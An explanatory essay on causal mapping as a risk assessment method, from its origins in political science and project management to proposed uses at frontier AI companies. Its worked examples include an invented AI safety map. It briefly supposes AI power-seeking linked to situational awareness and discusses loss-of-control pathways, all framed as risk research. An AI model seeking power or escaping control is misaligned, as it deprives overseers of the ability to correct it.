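# Causal mapping as a risk assessment technique for frontier AI

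## What is causal mapping, and where does it come from?

A causal map is a network of events or factors (nodes) joined by arrows (links), each of which records someone's belief that one node influences another. A link is positive if a rise in the first node raises the second, and negative if it lowers the second. Causal mapping means drawing such a map, usually in a group, and studying it for central nodes (those with many links, or on many paths) and for chains of influence that lead back to where they started. Risk managers use it to work out how risks affect one another. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended it to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

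A hypothetical map drawn by staff at an AI company might have three nodes: pressure to release a model early, time spent on safety testing, and flaws that reach users. The staff draw a negative link from pressure to testing time because they think a rushed team tests less. They draw another negative link from testing time to flaws because they think more testing catches more flaws. Together, the two links imply that more pressure leads to more flaws. Adding a link from flaws back to pressure creates a feedback loop, a chain that returns to its starting node. If public failures make managers cautious, the new link is negative and the loop is balancing, because flaws reduce the pressure that produced them. If managers respond by hurrying out a repaired version, the link is positive and the loop is reinforcing. Both responses are plausible, so two people working on the same map could easily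 give the link opposite signs.

An arrow in a causal map means that somebody believes one thing influences another. Finding out whether it does takes data or an experiment. Statisticians also draw arrows between variables, but they usually fit theirs to measurements, and most writers use the name "causal map" only for the qualitative kind.

Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind* shows how far such beliefs can differ. Özesmi collected 31 maps of the Kızılırmak Delta, a wetland on Turkey's Black Sea coast, from villagers, owners of holiday homes, conservation groups and government officials. The villagers' maps were more complex than those of the conservationists and officials and had significantly more variables, most of which concerned farming and livestock. Özesmi points out that people who emphasise different parts of a system need not be wrong about it.

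### Where the technique fits in a risk assessment

Risk managers have a fairly settled vocabulary, much of it from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on managing risk. They define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A risk source is a cause that, alone or with others, gives rise to a risk. An event is something that might happen, its consequences are what would follow, and its likelihood is the chance of it happening. For an AI company, weak access controls might be a risk source, the theft of a model an event, and criminal use of the model one of the consequences.

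ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into three steps. Risk identification establishes what could happen. Risk analysis examines causes, consequences and likelihood. Risk evaluation compares the results with the organisation's criteria, so that managers can decide which risks need action. In practice, people repeat these steps.

A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Risk management* (2019), catalogues techniques for carrying out these steps. It is better known as IEC 31010, and Malaysia adopted its text unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021). Causal mapping belongs mainly to the second step, analysis, though the boundary is loose. A table in the standard rates it as applicable to identifying risks and analysing their consequences, but not applicable to likelihood, the level of risk or evaluation. A company that has finished its map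 therefore still needs another method to estimate how probable anything on it is.

### From mazes to managers

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the phrase "cognitive map" in 1948 for the mental picture of a maze that, in his account, a rat builds and uses to find its way. These maps showed places rather than causal links.

The phrase acquired its causal sense in political science, when Robert Axelrod (1976), in *Structure of decision*, applied it to a diagram of a decision-maker's stated beliefs about a problem. The mathematics already existed for directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows, and for signed ones, which have a plus or minus on each arrow. Anthropologists have used signed graphs to represent the structure of societies. According to Özesmi, Axelrod used the graph to represent the assertions of the people under study instead of the researcher's own understanding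 of the world. The rule that an arrow stands for a belief comes from this change.

Axelrod's method began with a text, such as the minutes of a meeting. Coders broke it into simple assertions, each with a cause, a link and an effect. For example, the invented sentence "A garrison there would reduce the threat to the frontier" gives a negative link from garrison to threat. The coders then merged all of a speaker's assertions into one graph, with policy options generally at one end and the things the speaker valued at the other. To find what an option would do, they multiplied the signs along each path from the option to the valued outcome, so that two negatives made a positive, and then combined the paths. They could use the result to test consistency, since a person who acts on their beliefs should choose an option whose total effect is positive. The test cannot rank two options that both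 come out positive, because signs don't show how large an effect is.

One chapter of the book applies the method to the deliberations of the British Eastern Committee in 1918. Another, on the Syrian intervention in Jordan in 1970, is more relevant to risk assessment. Experts had mapped a hypothetical crisis before the real one broke out, and a later comparison with a map of the real crisis found a striking match. This is a single case, and experts drew both maps, but it shows that people used causal maps to look ahead almost from the start.

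The method suited documents in which nobody had stated probabilities. The analyst read what politicians had said and drew the map without involving them. By contrast, Colin Eden, an operational researcher who became professor of management science at Strathclyde University in Glasgow, worked with the people whose beliefs he mapped. Eden (1988), in *Cognitive mapping*, presented the approach as a tool for strategic management. Fiol and Huff (1992), in *Maps for Managers*, trace the thinking of Eden's group to the psychologist George Kelly's personal construct theory, and describe the group's view of the manager as a kind of scientist, always trying to make sense of the world in order to act in it. The group drew its maps in action research, where researchers help an organisation with a live problem while studying it.

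If someone combines the separate maps of five managers on a team, it is unclear whose beliefs the arrows record, a problem that a map of one politician's beliefs does not have. Eden, quoted by Özesmi, wrote in 1988 that the merged map no longer represents anyone's thinking and belongs to nobody. This objection is perhaps weaker for a map that a group argues over and draws together, since its members have at least heard each other's reasons.

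### The Channel Tunnel claim

The Strathclyde group began working on risk through a lawsuit. A contractor for the Channel Tunnel's shuttle wagons, which carry road vehicles by rail under the sea between England and France, went to court to recover the costs of disruption and delay. In *Modeling for Litigation*, Ackermann, Eden and Williams (1997) describe how they built the case with large cognitive maps, then influence models, and then system dynamics, a form of computer simulation that follows feedback through time, moving back and forth between the three. The contractor had to understand the modelling well enough to argue from it in court, and the judge had to be able to examine every part of it.

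Cooper had already simulated a project that went wrong, in work published in 1980 on a claim by Ingalls Shipbuilding. The Strathclyde team added the mapping, which gave their simulation its causal structure.

Terry Williams, a member of the team, gives a simplified version of the map in *The Nature of Risk in Complex Projects* (2017). The trouble started with a major design change after a fire and a continuous run of small delays in getting the owner to approve designs. The timescale was very tight, so managers ran more activities in parallel than made engineering sense. Activities that run in parallel depend on each other, so each one took longer. This added to the delay, which led managers to run even more activities in parallel.

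A second loop ran through the "system freeze", the point after which engineers stop changing the overall design. Delay pushed the freeze back, so engineers had to work on parts whose surroundings could still change. When the surroundings did change, they had to redo some of the work, which caused further delay.

Much of the damage in this account came through sensible reactions. Most managers would try doing more things at once on a late project, and here it made the project later. An engineer's list of technical faults would not include how managers respond to events or how the workforce behaves. Williams argues that a causal account of a complex project has to include both, partly because tired or disheartened people make more mistakes.

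However, the team was working for the contractor, and its stated aim was to make the claim more persuasive as well as more coherent and verifiable. A map in which the owner's slow approvals help to start the chain was useful to the contractor. The loops may well have been real, but a model built for a claimant is weak evidence that the method would have found the same causes if the team had not been working for either side.

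### Risk systemicity

Projects usually track risks in a risk register, a list in which managers typically note each risk's likelihood, its consequences and what they intend to do about it. Ackermann, Eden and colleagues (2007) argued in *Systemic risk assessment* that registers leave out the interaction between risks. When one risk occurs, it can make others worse, and a group of risks can matter more than the sum of its members. They called this risk systemicity.

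Suppose a risk register lists late approvals and design changes, each with an expected delay of one month. Added up, that makes two months. But if both happen on a tight schedule, managers start running tasks in parallel, which leads to rework, and the project finishes four months late. The extra two months come from the links between these events, which the register has no place to record.

The 2007 paper is about a large multinational company whose business is running projects. The researchers had analysed several of its projects that had suffered massive cost overruns. Because of those analyses, the company began to take systemicity seriously and engaged the researchers to build a "Risk Filter", a tool for spotting areas of exposure on future projects and giving managers a framework for investigating them. By the end of May 2003, nine divisions had used the filter on more than 60 major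 projects, and 450 people had completed it. The company made it standard on all its projects, used it at several stages of each one, and stored the results in a database.

These are good adoption figures for a method that came from a university department. They show that managers found the filter worth filling in, but they don't measure whether the later projects overran by less.

Other people who study large projects have noticed the same clustering. Williams cites Merrow, who concluded from a large database of megaprojects that "bad things tend to happen in groups, not individually". Williams also argues that item-by-item methods can lead managers to focus on the wrong risks. But he reports that the evidence that risk management improves projects at all is mixed, and that de Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann found that simply identifying risks had the most effect. If that is right, a plain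 list already provides much of the benefit, and a map is worth the extra effort only if the links add enough to justify it. The sharpest criticism of registers here also comes from the people who developed the alternative.

### The entry in IEC 31010

By 2019, causal mapping was included in the international standard IEC 31010. The second edition increased the number of techniques in the catalogue, and clause B.6.1 describes causal mapping under the heading of dependencies and interactions. The only other technique there is cross impact analysis, in which experts estimate how the occurrence of each event would change the probability of the others. The general text on dependencies and interactions, which Standards Malaysia reproduces, closely resembles the Strathclyde papers. It describes how some risks make others more or less likely, how the links can form cascades or loops, and how treating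 one risk may help or harm elsewhere. The clause is also connected to those papers through Fran Ackermann, who is an author of both works it lists for further detail.

The clause allows for two uses. In forensic use, people map an event that has already happened, such as a project overrun or a system failure, to find what triggered it and how the effects spread. The clause notes that establishing causality in this way may be critical to claims, which describes the Channel Tunnel case without naming it. In proactive use, people map what could happen, so that they can plan for connected risks together instead of one at a time. They can also repeat the workshop at intervals as the risks change.

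The uses share a method but differ in how far anyone can check the result. Someone mapping a past failure can compare the arrows with reports, correspondence and dates. A group mapping a future failure can draw on documents and past cases, but no record yet exists of the events on its map, so the map depends much more on who takes part. The limited successes of the shuttle wagons work came from forensic mapping, whereas an AI company that wanted to anticipate a catastrophe would need proactive mapping.

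The catalogue explicitly makes no recommendation about how well any technique it includes works in given circumstances. It describes the techniques as likely to be most useful where complexity is moderate and some information is available, and warns that conventional analysis may not be useful or meaningful for very novel problems.

Koessler and Schuett presented causal mapping to AI companies in a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, but it came out of political science and management research. It entered risk management through cost overruns and a contractor's claim for money. Most of the techniques in the IEC standard, by contrast, originated in the technical domain, according to the standard's introduction. Causal mapping's history is a reason to take it seriously as a way of getting people's beliefs about causes onto paper, but it isn't evidence that the technique helps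 to prevent accidents.

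## How is a causal map built and read?

To build a causal map, a group lists events that bear on a question, sorts them, and draws arrows between them. The group then looks for the nodes and loops that deserve attention. Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe much the same steps in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* and illustrate them with an energy project in the Shetland Islands.

Shetland had no link to the mainland grid and got most of its electricity from an ageing power station at Lerwick. The local distribution company was testing ways to use more renewable energy before it planned a replacement. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues ran risk workshops for the company, which they describe in *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (2012) and a later journal version, *Systemic risk elicitation* (2014). They later evaluated their own work, including the parts that went badly,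 which makes the case unusually informative.

### Choosing the question and the people

A facilitator starts with a focal question, which determines what belongs on the map. *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice*, by Howick, Ackermann and colleagues, describes a typical one from Shetland, about the risks and opportunities affecting the design of an energy system that would meet the islands' foreseeable needs. That question was broad enough to include politics and staffing, whereas a question about which components might fail would have produced a very different map.

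The researchers held three workshops of 4 to 5 hours, each with 8 to 16 people. University researchers and the company's project managers attended the first, which was a pilot. Islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, attended the second, and the company's technical staff attended the third. The researchers kept the three maps separate because the company wanted to know which group each insight had come from. A risk that emerged in all three workshops carried more weight. Keeping the maps separate avoids some of the problems with merged maps that Eden pointed out, although each map was still the joint product of a group.

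The regulator and a key supplier didn't take part, and other invitees couldn't make the dates. The regulator's absence matters most, because the company needed its approval and the participants had to guess at its concerns. Readers can't see this kind of gap in a finished map, because nobody knows which nodes and links the missing people would have added.

*Elicitation, analysis and mitigation of systemic pandemic risks* (Gonzalez, Eden and colleagues, 2021) describes a more systematic way of choosing participants, used to map the risks of Covid-19 in southern Norway. Advisers proposed 65 candidates in total and noted which topics each could speak about. The team scored the candidates, capped the group at 16 and required at least one person for every topic. It also kept a place for a "remarkable person", someone who had no ties to the others and was likely to say something surprising. No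 senior hospital manager attended, and some participants dropped out to deal with urgent Covid problems, so the people who know most about a crisis may be the hardest to get into a workshop about it.

### Collecting and sorting events

In Shetland, participants sat in pairs at laptops and typed risks into Group Explorer software. Everyone could contribute at once, and each statement appeared on a shared screen without its writer's name. Ackermann and colleagues wanted anonymity because people tend to conform when others can see who said what.

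Participants were anonymous to the rest of the room, but each participant's partner knew what the pair had typed, the facilitator could see on a separate screen who was contributing what, and the software logged who had entered each item. Staff who intend to criticise their own managers should know beforehand that the organisers can identify them.

The shared screen also let people build on each other's ideas. Gonzalez and colleagues instead had participants enter risks without seeing each other's entries, then revealed the full set. This blind entry keeps early contributions from steering later ones, but it probably produces more duplicates and means participants miss some ideas that others' entries would have prompted. Neither team compared the two approaches. A group with enough time could do a blind round, then an open one.

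Koessler and Schuett's examples of events from the Shetland map include missed deadlines, a rise in energy prices and tenants not signing up to the scheme. While participants typed, the facilitator sorted their statements into themes. Sorting keeps a growing list manageable, and a theme with few entries prompts people to think about what they have missed. But the themes don't show which events cause which. Two problems with suppliers may be unrelated even though they share a theme, and a supplier's delay may well put tenants off.

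### Drawing and justifying links

When the participants could think of no more risks, they drew arrows between them. An arrow from risk A to risk B meant that A may lead to B. The participants explained their reasons for the arrows, and in doing so they identified new risks. Suppose someone links late equipment to higher costs and a colleague asks how. The answer, that contractors would charge for waiting, might become a new node between the other two.

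The Norwegian group reviewed its links in a second workshop. Participants argued for removing risks or changing arrows, and often debated whether a link rested on evidence, experience or judgement. Recording the answer beside each link seems worthwhile, because otherwise a well-documented link and a guess appear as identical arrows on the finished map.

A link also needs a sign if the group wants to study feedback. The Shetland definition has no sign and covers only cases where one problem makes another more likely. This fits a common convention. The Open University, in its teaching material on cognitive maps, tells readers to assume that unsigned links are positive. Such links can show how problems spread, but a map with only positive links cannot contain a balancing loop.

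Williams regards plus and minus signs as essential for finding reinforcing feedback, and says that a group must first turn its rough concepts into clearly defined variables. For example, a group might replace "tenants not signing up", which is an event, with "number of tenants in the scheme", which can rise or fall, so that people can say what a rise would do to something else. Newcomers often take "positive" to mean "good", so a facilitator should explain the signs at the start. The link from house fires to insurance premiums is positive because more fires lead to higher premiums, even though both are unwelcome.

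### What the number of links indicates

The three Shetland maps differed in size and in how densely the participants had linked them:

| Workshop | Statements | Links | Links per statement | Links beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project team (pilot) | 145 | 150 | 1.03 | 6 |
| Islanders | 207 | 290 | 1.40 | 84 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.26 | 42 |

Ackermann and colleagues use the ratio of statements to links as a first indication of how systemic the participants think the risks are. The last column shows why this ratio is informative. Joining 145 statements into a single connected map takes at least 144 links. A connected map with exactly 144 links is a tree, which has no closed circles and so can't contain a feedback loop. If the pilot map was connected, it had only 6 links beyond this minimum. Some of those may not have created feedback loops, because the arrows in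 a loop must all point the same way round.

Users of Eden's approach, strategic options development and analysis, have long expected a map to have 1.15 to 1.20 links per concept. The pilot's ratio was below this range, and the ratios from the two later workshops were above it. Georgiou (2009), in *A graph-theoretic perspective on the links-to-concepts ratio expected in cognitive maps*, points out that a tree can never reach the expected ratio. A map that reaches it may still be only minimally connected, so a ratio in the expected range does not guarantee a rich map.

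The pilot's figure was low because the facilitators spent more of that session on themes, which left less time for links. They changed the balance for the later workshops. The islanders' workshop produced the most material, which the researchers attribute to its having the most participants. So the ratio partly reflects how the facilitators ran the session. If two teams map the same risk and one finds far fewer links, the first thing to check is how long each team spent looking for them.

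### Finding the important nodes and loops

During each workshop, the facilitator picked out the risks that affected, and were affected by, many others. Participants, mostly in pairs, then rated these key risks from 0 to 100, giving 0 to the risk they believed would have the least impact on the project if it occurred and 100 to the one that could have the greatest. In a second exercise, they considered which risks were most probable in the next six months, and which by 2013, when the company was due to confirm its choice of energy sources to the regulator. The pairs saw the combined results on the shared screen and discussed their differences.

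These ratings are relative. A zero means "least serious of the risks on this list", which could still be very serious, and a 70 from the islanders need not mean the same as a 70 from the engineers. The facilitator also chose the key risks by their links before anyone rated them, so a severe risk with few links might never have been rated. A group worried about catastrophes should probably add such risks to the list by hand.

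After the workshops, the researchers analysed the maps more fully, looking first for statements with extensive effects, both on their immediate neighbours and across the whole map, and then for feedback loops. Analysts can measure a statement's centrality in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result. *How analyzing mental maps fail* applies several common analysis methods to maps by 30 graduate students and reports that the methods gave inconsistent results.

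Feedback loops quickly become too numerous to inspect by eye. The Norwegian map had about 180 risks and more than 4 million loops. The number of loops is a poor measure of the size of the danger, because loops that share nodes combine into further loops and a few extra arrows can multiply the count.

Gonzalez and colleagues used software to find the risks that appeared in the most loops, and the links whose removal would break the most loops. The group then looked for practical measures that would remove such a risk, disable such a link, or reverse the link's effect so that a reinforcing loop became a balancing one. After each strategy session, the analysts assumed the measures had worked, removed the treated risks from the map, and searched again for the next priority. The team called the exercise a proof of concept, and it didn't test whether the chosen measures reduced infections.

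### Reporting and updating the map

People who had not been in the Shetland workshops found the maps overwhelming and said they preferred lists. This is a problem because the technique's main advantage is that it keeps the links that lists leave out. The researchers compromised by reporting both maps and lists of key themes, which kept some of the structure. Another option is to show a manager only one node and those within a step or two of it.

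The participants were more enthusiastic. One said the workshop "covered lots of potential risks that we hadn't thought about before". Another said that traditional assessments bring together similar people who "go where you know", whereas focusing on links in the workshop had turned up things behind the familiar risks. The researchers who ran the workshops also conducted the interviews, so the participants were likely being somewhat polite.

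The company's later actions are better evidence. It told Howick and colleagues that the workshops had affected which risks it included in its assessments, including those it reported to the regulator, and it used risk workshops again on later projects. But when the researchers asked the project's second manager for examples of how the workshops had affected day-to-day risk assessment, he struggled to give any. He thought people might have changed their behaviour without noticing, and said nobody could know what would have happened without the workshops. He got more from a later decision tree comparing designs for the new power station. Many of its uncertainties came from the workshops, and company experts then assigned probabilities to them.

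Updating the map proved difficult. Although software makes a map easy to change, someone still has to set aside time to do it. The researchers sent participants workbooks with sections of the map so that they could add risks and links in their own time, but got very little back. They suggest that participants found the workbooks unfamiliar and put other work first. The researchers had also planned to bring the same groups back after a year to see how the risks had changed, but they repeated only the workshop with the company's technical staff, 13 months after the first.

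### A small example from frontier AI

The following map is invented. Suppose staff at an AI company ask what might lead to a serious incident involving one of their models, and settle on six nodes: competitive pressure (A), speed of release (F), time for safety testing (T), dangerous capabilities missed (M), serious incidents (I) and regulatory pressure (R). They draw eight links:

| Link | Sign | The staff's reasoning |
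|---|---|---|
| A to F | + | Pressure from rivals makes the company release sooner |
| F to A | + | Rivals respond to fast releases by speeding up |
| F to T | − | A faster schedule leaves less time for tests |
| T to M | − | Longer testing misses fewer dangerous capabilities |
| M to I | + | Capabilities nobody noticed lead to harm after release |
| I to R | + | Incidents prompt regulators to act |
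| R to T | + | Regulators demand more testing |
| R to F | − | Regulators slow releases down |

Counting the links at each node gives a first indication of which nodes are central. Speed of release has the most links, with two incoming and two outgoing. Testing time and regulatory pressure have three each, and the other nodes have two each.

Counting paths ranks the nodes differently. The six nodes form 30 pairs of start and destination, each with one shortest route. T, M, I and R are each an intermediate step on nine of these routes, F on eight, and A on none. Every route from testing time to regulatory pressure passes through missed capabilities and serious incidents, which looked minor when the staff counted links. A company that looked only at the link count might concentrate on its release schedule and neglect the quality of its tests.

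To read the loops, the staff multiply the signs along each one. An even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. The map has three loops:

- **A to F to A** has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Faster releases raise competitive pressure, which speeds up releases again.
- **T to M to I to R to T** has one minus sign, so it is balancing. Less testing leads to more missed capabilities, more incidents and more regulatory pressure, which restores testing time.
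- **F to T to M to I to R to F** has three minus signs, so it is also balancing. Faster releases eventually cause incidents, and regulators slow the releases down.

Both balancing loops run through serious incidents. The race between companies can therefore speed up on this map with nothing to counteract it until harm has occurred. To judge whether the correction would then be strong enough, the staff would need at least weights on the links, as in a fuzzy cognitive map.

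The example also shows why the Norwegian rule about links needs care. The links from T to M, M to I and I to R each belong to two loops, more than any other link. A team that only wanted to break as many loops as possible could therefore cut the link from incidents to regulatory pressure (I to R) and remove the only correction on the map. The rule makes sense when nearly all the loops are vicious, as they were on the pandemic map.

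It is more useful to ask what new link would make the correction happen sooner. Suppose independent testers examined each model before release and told the regulator what the company had missed. That would add a positive link from M to R and create two new balancing loops, T to M to R to T and F to T to M to R to F, neither of which passes through serious incidents. The loops would work only if the testers found problems that the company's own staff had not.

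A more obvious proposal is to delay a release whenever the company's own tests find something dangerous. The staff could add a node for dangerous capabilities found (D), with a positive link from T to D and a negative one from D to F. The new loop, from F to T to D and back to F, is reinforcing because it has two minus signs. A careful company tests more, so it finds more and slows down, which gives it more time to test. The same loop keeps a hurried company moving fast, because it tests less and finds less reason to slow down. On this map, the proposal would help a company that was already careful but do little for one in a hurry, unless a minimum testing period kept the release schedule from shortening the tests.

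## How could frontier AI developers use it, and what has been tried?

Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies use causal mapping to study how a model's dangerous abilities affect one another and how competition affects safety. A few researchers have drawn causal maps of related questions, though mostly on their own rather than in a workshop.

### How the technique made the list

Koessler and Schuett started from the catalogue in IEC 31010 and added popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100, although most of the popular ones were in the catalogue. They dropped techniques that neglect unlikely but very severe events, and those that handle only business risks, because an AI catastrophe would harm society as a whole. They also dropped techniques for making staff reliable at routine tasks, and many that engineers had devised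 for hardware failures. From the rest, they favoured techniques that handle interactions between events, combine different people's views and help people think about the future. They generally preferred qualitative techniques, since nobody has a good way to estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Causal mapping meets these criteria well, and it can show relationships that simpler diagrams leave out. Fault trees branch backwards from a failure and event trees branch forwards, but both reduce a risk to straight chains of events that either happen or don't. The fishbone method, in which people work back from a risk by repeatedly asking why, made the final ten but can't represent feedback loops.

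The review sorts its ten techniques into three grades and places causal mapping in the middle one, "recommended". The "strongly recommended" techniques are risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; risk matrices, which rank risks by consequence and likelihood; and the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts anonymously and revise them after reading each other's reasons.

This order seems sensible. A company needs a list of risks before it can link them, and it needs some idea of likelihood before it can decide which to treat. The Delphi technique also has better evidence behind it. Koessler and Schuett cite a review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi usually beats both unstructured discussion and the average of individual judgements for near-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett offer no comparable evidence for causal mapping.

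### What a company could map

The first proposal is for staff to take a list of dangerous capabilities and propensities, meaning what a model can do and what it tends to do, and map which ones enable or hinder others. For example, they might ask how situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, affects its tendency to seek power. If one capability seemed to enable several others, the company could test for it first or direct safety research at it.

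Researchers could test some of these links by experiment, which is rarely possible with links about politics or large projects. For instance, they could compare versions of a model that differ in situational awareness and measure whether power-seeking differs too. They could then treat the map as a list of hypotheses and use its central nodes to choose which to test first.

Koessler and Schuett also think the technique may be particularly helpful for competitive dynamics. Their example is a map of what would happen if outside auditors examined AI companies. Such a map might help a company decide whether to announce an audit before or after it happens, and whether the auditors should publish their findings.

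Suppose staff in this example draw a positive link from published findings to pressure on rivals to hire auditors. Someone then points out that publication also gives companies a reason to choose a lenient auditor. Both links are plausible, but the first supports the policy and the second counts against it. The map doesn't show which is stronger, but it makes it harder to adopt the policy for the first reason and forget the second.

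Koessler and Schuett reproduce a causal map of AI regulation that Losi drew in 2023. One link runs from ineffective regulation to lower support for new regulation. If more support also makes effective regulation more likely, the two links form a reinforcing loop. An ineffective first law would then make a stronger second one less likely, while an effective first law would make the next one easier to pass.

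Maps could also help people who disagree about the future of AI. Two long scenarios may end differently because of a single assumption several steps back, which is easier to find when both are drawn as diagrams.

### When to map, and what it would cost

Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, and especially before training a model and before deploying it, but they don't specify when to use causal mapping. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% before training.

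Before training, nobody has measured the new model's abilities, so a causal map would record guesses about which abilities might emerge together. Before deployment, the developer has test results and can correct some of those guesses. The developer could also compare the two versions of the map to see how good the guesses were.

Koessler and Schuett's main argument for the technique is that people who don't deliberately look for interactions will probably miss some. They also describe it as relatively simple and quick. It is both compared with a Delphi exercise, which can take months, but a workshop like those in Shetland still takes 32 to 80 hours of participants' time, not counting the analysis of the map.

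They add that software allows people to take part remotely and anonymously. This could help experts from rival companies work together, and might ease worries about business secrets. The second hope seems optimistic, because a node describing an unreleased model's surprising ability would reveal the secret to everyone in the session, even if nobody knew who wrote it.

### Warning signs of transformative AI

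*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) is the fullest published example. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warning signs, or "canaries", of AI progress that could transform society. They reasoned that if some abilities make many others possible, progress on those abilities should come first and give governments and the public time to respond.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what prevented machine learning from reaching this level. This was a good question because researchers know the limits of the methods they use every day much better than they know the route to human-level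 AI. Cremer and Whittlestone turned each limitation into a milestone. For example, if an expert had said that systems couldn't reason about causes, causal reasoning became a node. Their appendix lists 34 of these abilities.

Next they drew arrows. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B meant that progress on A would allow further progress on B. They then looked for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that other milestones could not get around. Three candidates emerged:

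| Warning sign | What it means | Some abilities it might unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled representations | Breaking an input into separate, abstract parts that a system can reuse | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve and revise it | Continual learning, reinterpreting old data, analogical reasoning |
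| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Causal reasoning |

The paper gives a reason for each arrow connected to flexible memory. For instance, a system can't learn continuously unless it can retrieve and modify what it learned before. Giving reasons like this opens a map to criticism, because readers can say exactly where they disagree.

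However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows by themselves. Their method calls for a varied group of experts to debate the links and vote if they can't agree, and they describe their own map as far from definitive. The 25 interviewees supplied the nodes, but the choice of warning signs depended on how many of Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows left each node. When Koessler and Schuett write that the exercise "found" certain abilities to be potentially crucial, they make it sound more like a result than Cremer and Whittlestone did.

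As of late 2026, AI models clearly have several of the downstream abilities. They write grammatical text, understand long documents and answer questions about images. They also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which easily meets the appendix's description of mathematical reasoning.

This is weak evidence that the map's links are correct. Take the arrow from disentangled representations to mathematical reasoning. If it means that the second *requires* the first, then either today's models have disentangled representations or the arrow is wrong. Finding out which would require an agreed test for such representations, and the map only defines them. If the arrow means only that the first *helps* with the second, then a model that reasoned well without disentangled representations wouldn't refute it, because the model could have learned to reason another way.

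Flexible memory raises the same difficulty. An AI agent that saves notes to a file and rereads them later can store, retrieve and revise knowledge. Whether this meets the milestone depends on how broadly one reads the definition.

The abilities may also have a common cause. Developers have trained larger models on more data since 2021, and many abilities have improved together as a result. A map could therefore include all the right abilities but be wrong about which ones lead to others. Its warning signs would then be of little use, because they would appear at about the same time as what they were meant to warn of.

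Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that only a trial that tracks the method's predictions can show how accurate it is. A developer repeating the exercise could make this possible by setting a test and a pass mark for every milestone in advance, then recording when models passed each test. These records would reveal any arrow whose supposed effect arrived before its cause, though they wouldn't prove that one ability caused another.

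They would rather watch a few false warning signs than miss a real one, so they favour a low threshold for calling something a canary. They also worry that a good map of the route to advanced AI could speed up progress by showing researchers what to work on. This worry seems serious for a company that builds frontier models, since the people who receive the map may also decide what to build next.

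### Maps of paths to catastrophe

Michael Aird made diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk. They show general paths to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In the basic version, someone develops dangerous information, it spreads, someone uses it, harm follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes permanent. Aird then adds paths that skip some of these steps. For example, a pathogen might escape from a laboratory by accident, so nobody has to spread the information or use it deliberately.

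The shortcuts matter because each precaution in the diagrams targets a particular step. A rule against publishing dangerous research does not prevent a laboratory accident, and a seed bank helps only if there are survivors to use it. The diagrams help find such gaps, but Aird did not design them to capture feedback loops or interactions between risks, and capturing these is the main reason to use a causal map.

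*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI and describes the work as qualitative causal mapping. It covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart from one to the next. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers could limit the tool's capabilities at the start of this path, and health authorities could limit a pandemic at the end.

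This works well for attacks that proceed step by step. It works less well for gradual loss of control, which Chin classes as non-linear, a category that includes feedback loops and cascades. The paper still describes the pathway as a chain in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. One step, in which companies that replace workers pressure their rivals to do the same, would turn part of this chain into a loop.

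Chin also analyses the six risks separately, while noting that they would interact. For example, an AI race could lead to a cyberattack on autonomous weapons. Six separate flowcharts cannot show that link, which is the same problem the Strathclyde group had with risk registers.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes a 2026 project by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues that focused on feedback. The team began by writing short causal stories about AI in plain English. Half the team looked for research that supported or challenged the stories, and the other half drew diagrams from them. To keep the diagram manageable, they included a node only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of the stories. They then turned the diagram into a simulation.

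In one loop, AI capabilities speed up the research that produces further capabilities. In another, growing capabilities cause harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Activists strengthen the second loop and industry lobbying weakens it.

The team also built a much smaller model of a growing capacity and something that limits it, which shows what numbers can add to a map. A simple pair of equations behaves in the way they describe. Let C be the capacity and L the limiter:

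- dC/dt = a(C − L)
- dL/dt = b(C − L)

Here a is the rate at which the gap between them drives growth, and b is the rate at which the same gap turns into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap's rate of change, which is (a − b) times its size. If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, capacity grows linearly. If b is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

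Suppose there is no limiter at first and a is 0.5 per year. Capacity levels off at twice its starting value if b is 1.0 and at six times its starting value if b is 0.6, but it never levels off if b is 0.4. The causal map has the same nodes and signs in all three cases, so a company can't conclude from a balancing loop that capacity will level off.

Delays also matter, but causal maps rarely show how long a cause takes to produce its effect. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on modelling the loss of control of AI, quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on how time lags, such as the years that standards can take, weaken a control loop.

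Nobody has measured a or b for AI regulation, and the larger simulation depends on many values like them. Its builders revise the model when its output seems implausible, so the model is unlikely to change their intuitions. They had not yet tested how sensitive the results are to the inputs. They say the simulation was mainly useful for focusing their own research, which is probably right.

### Mapping an incident

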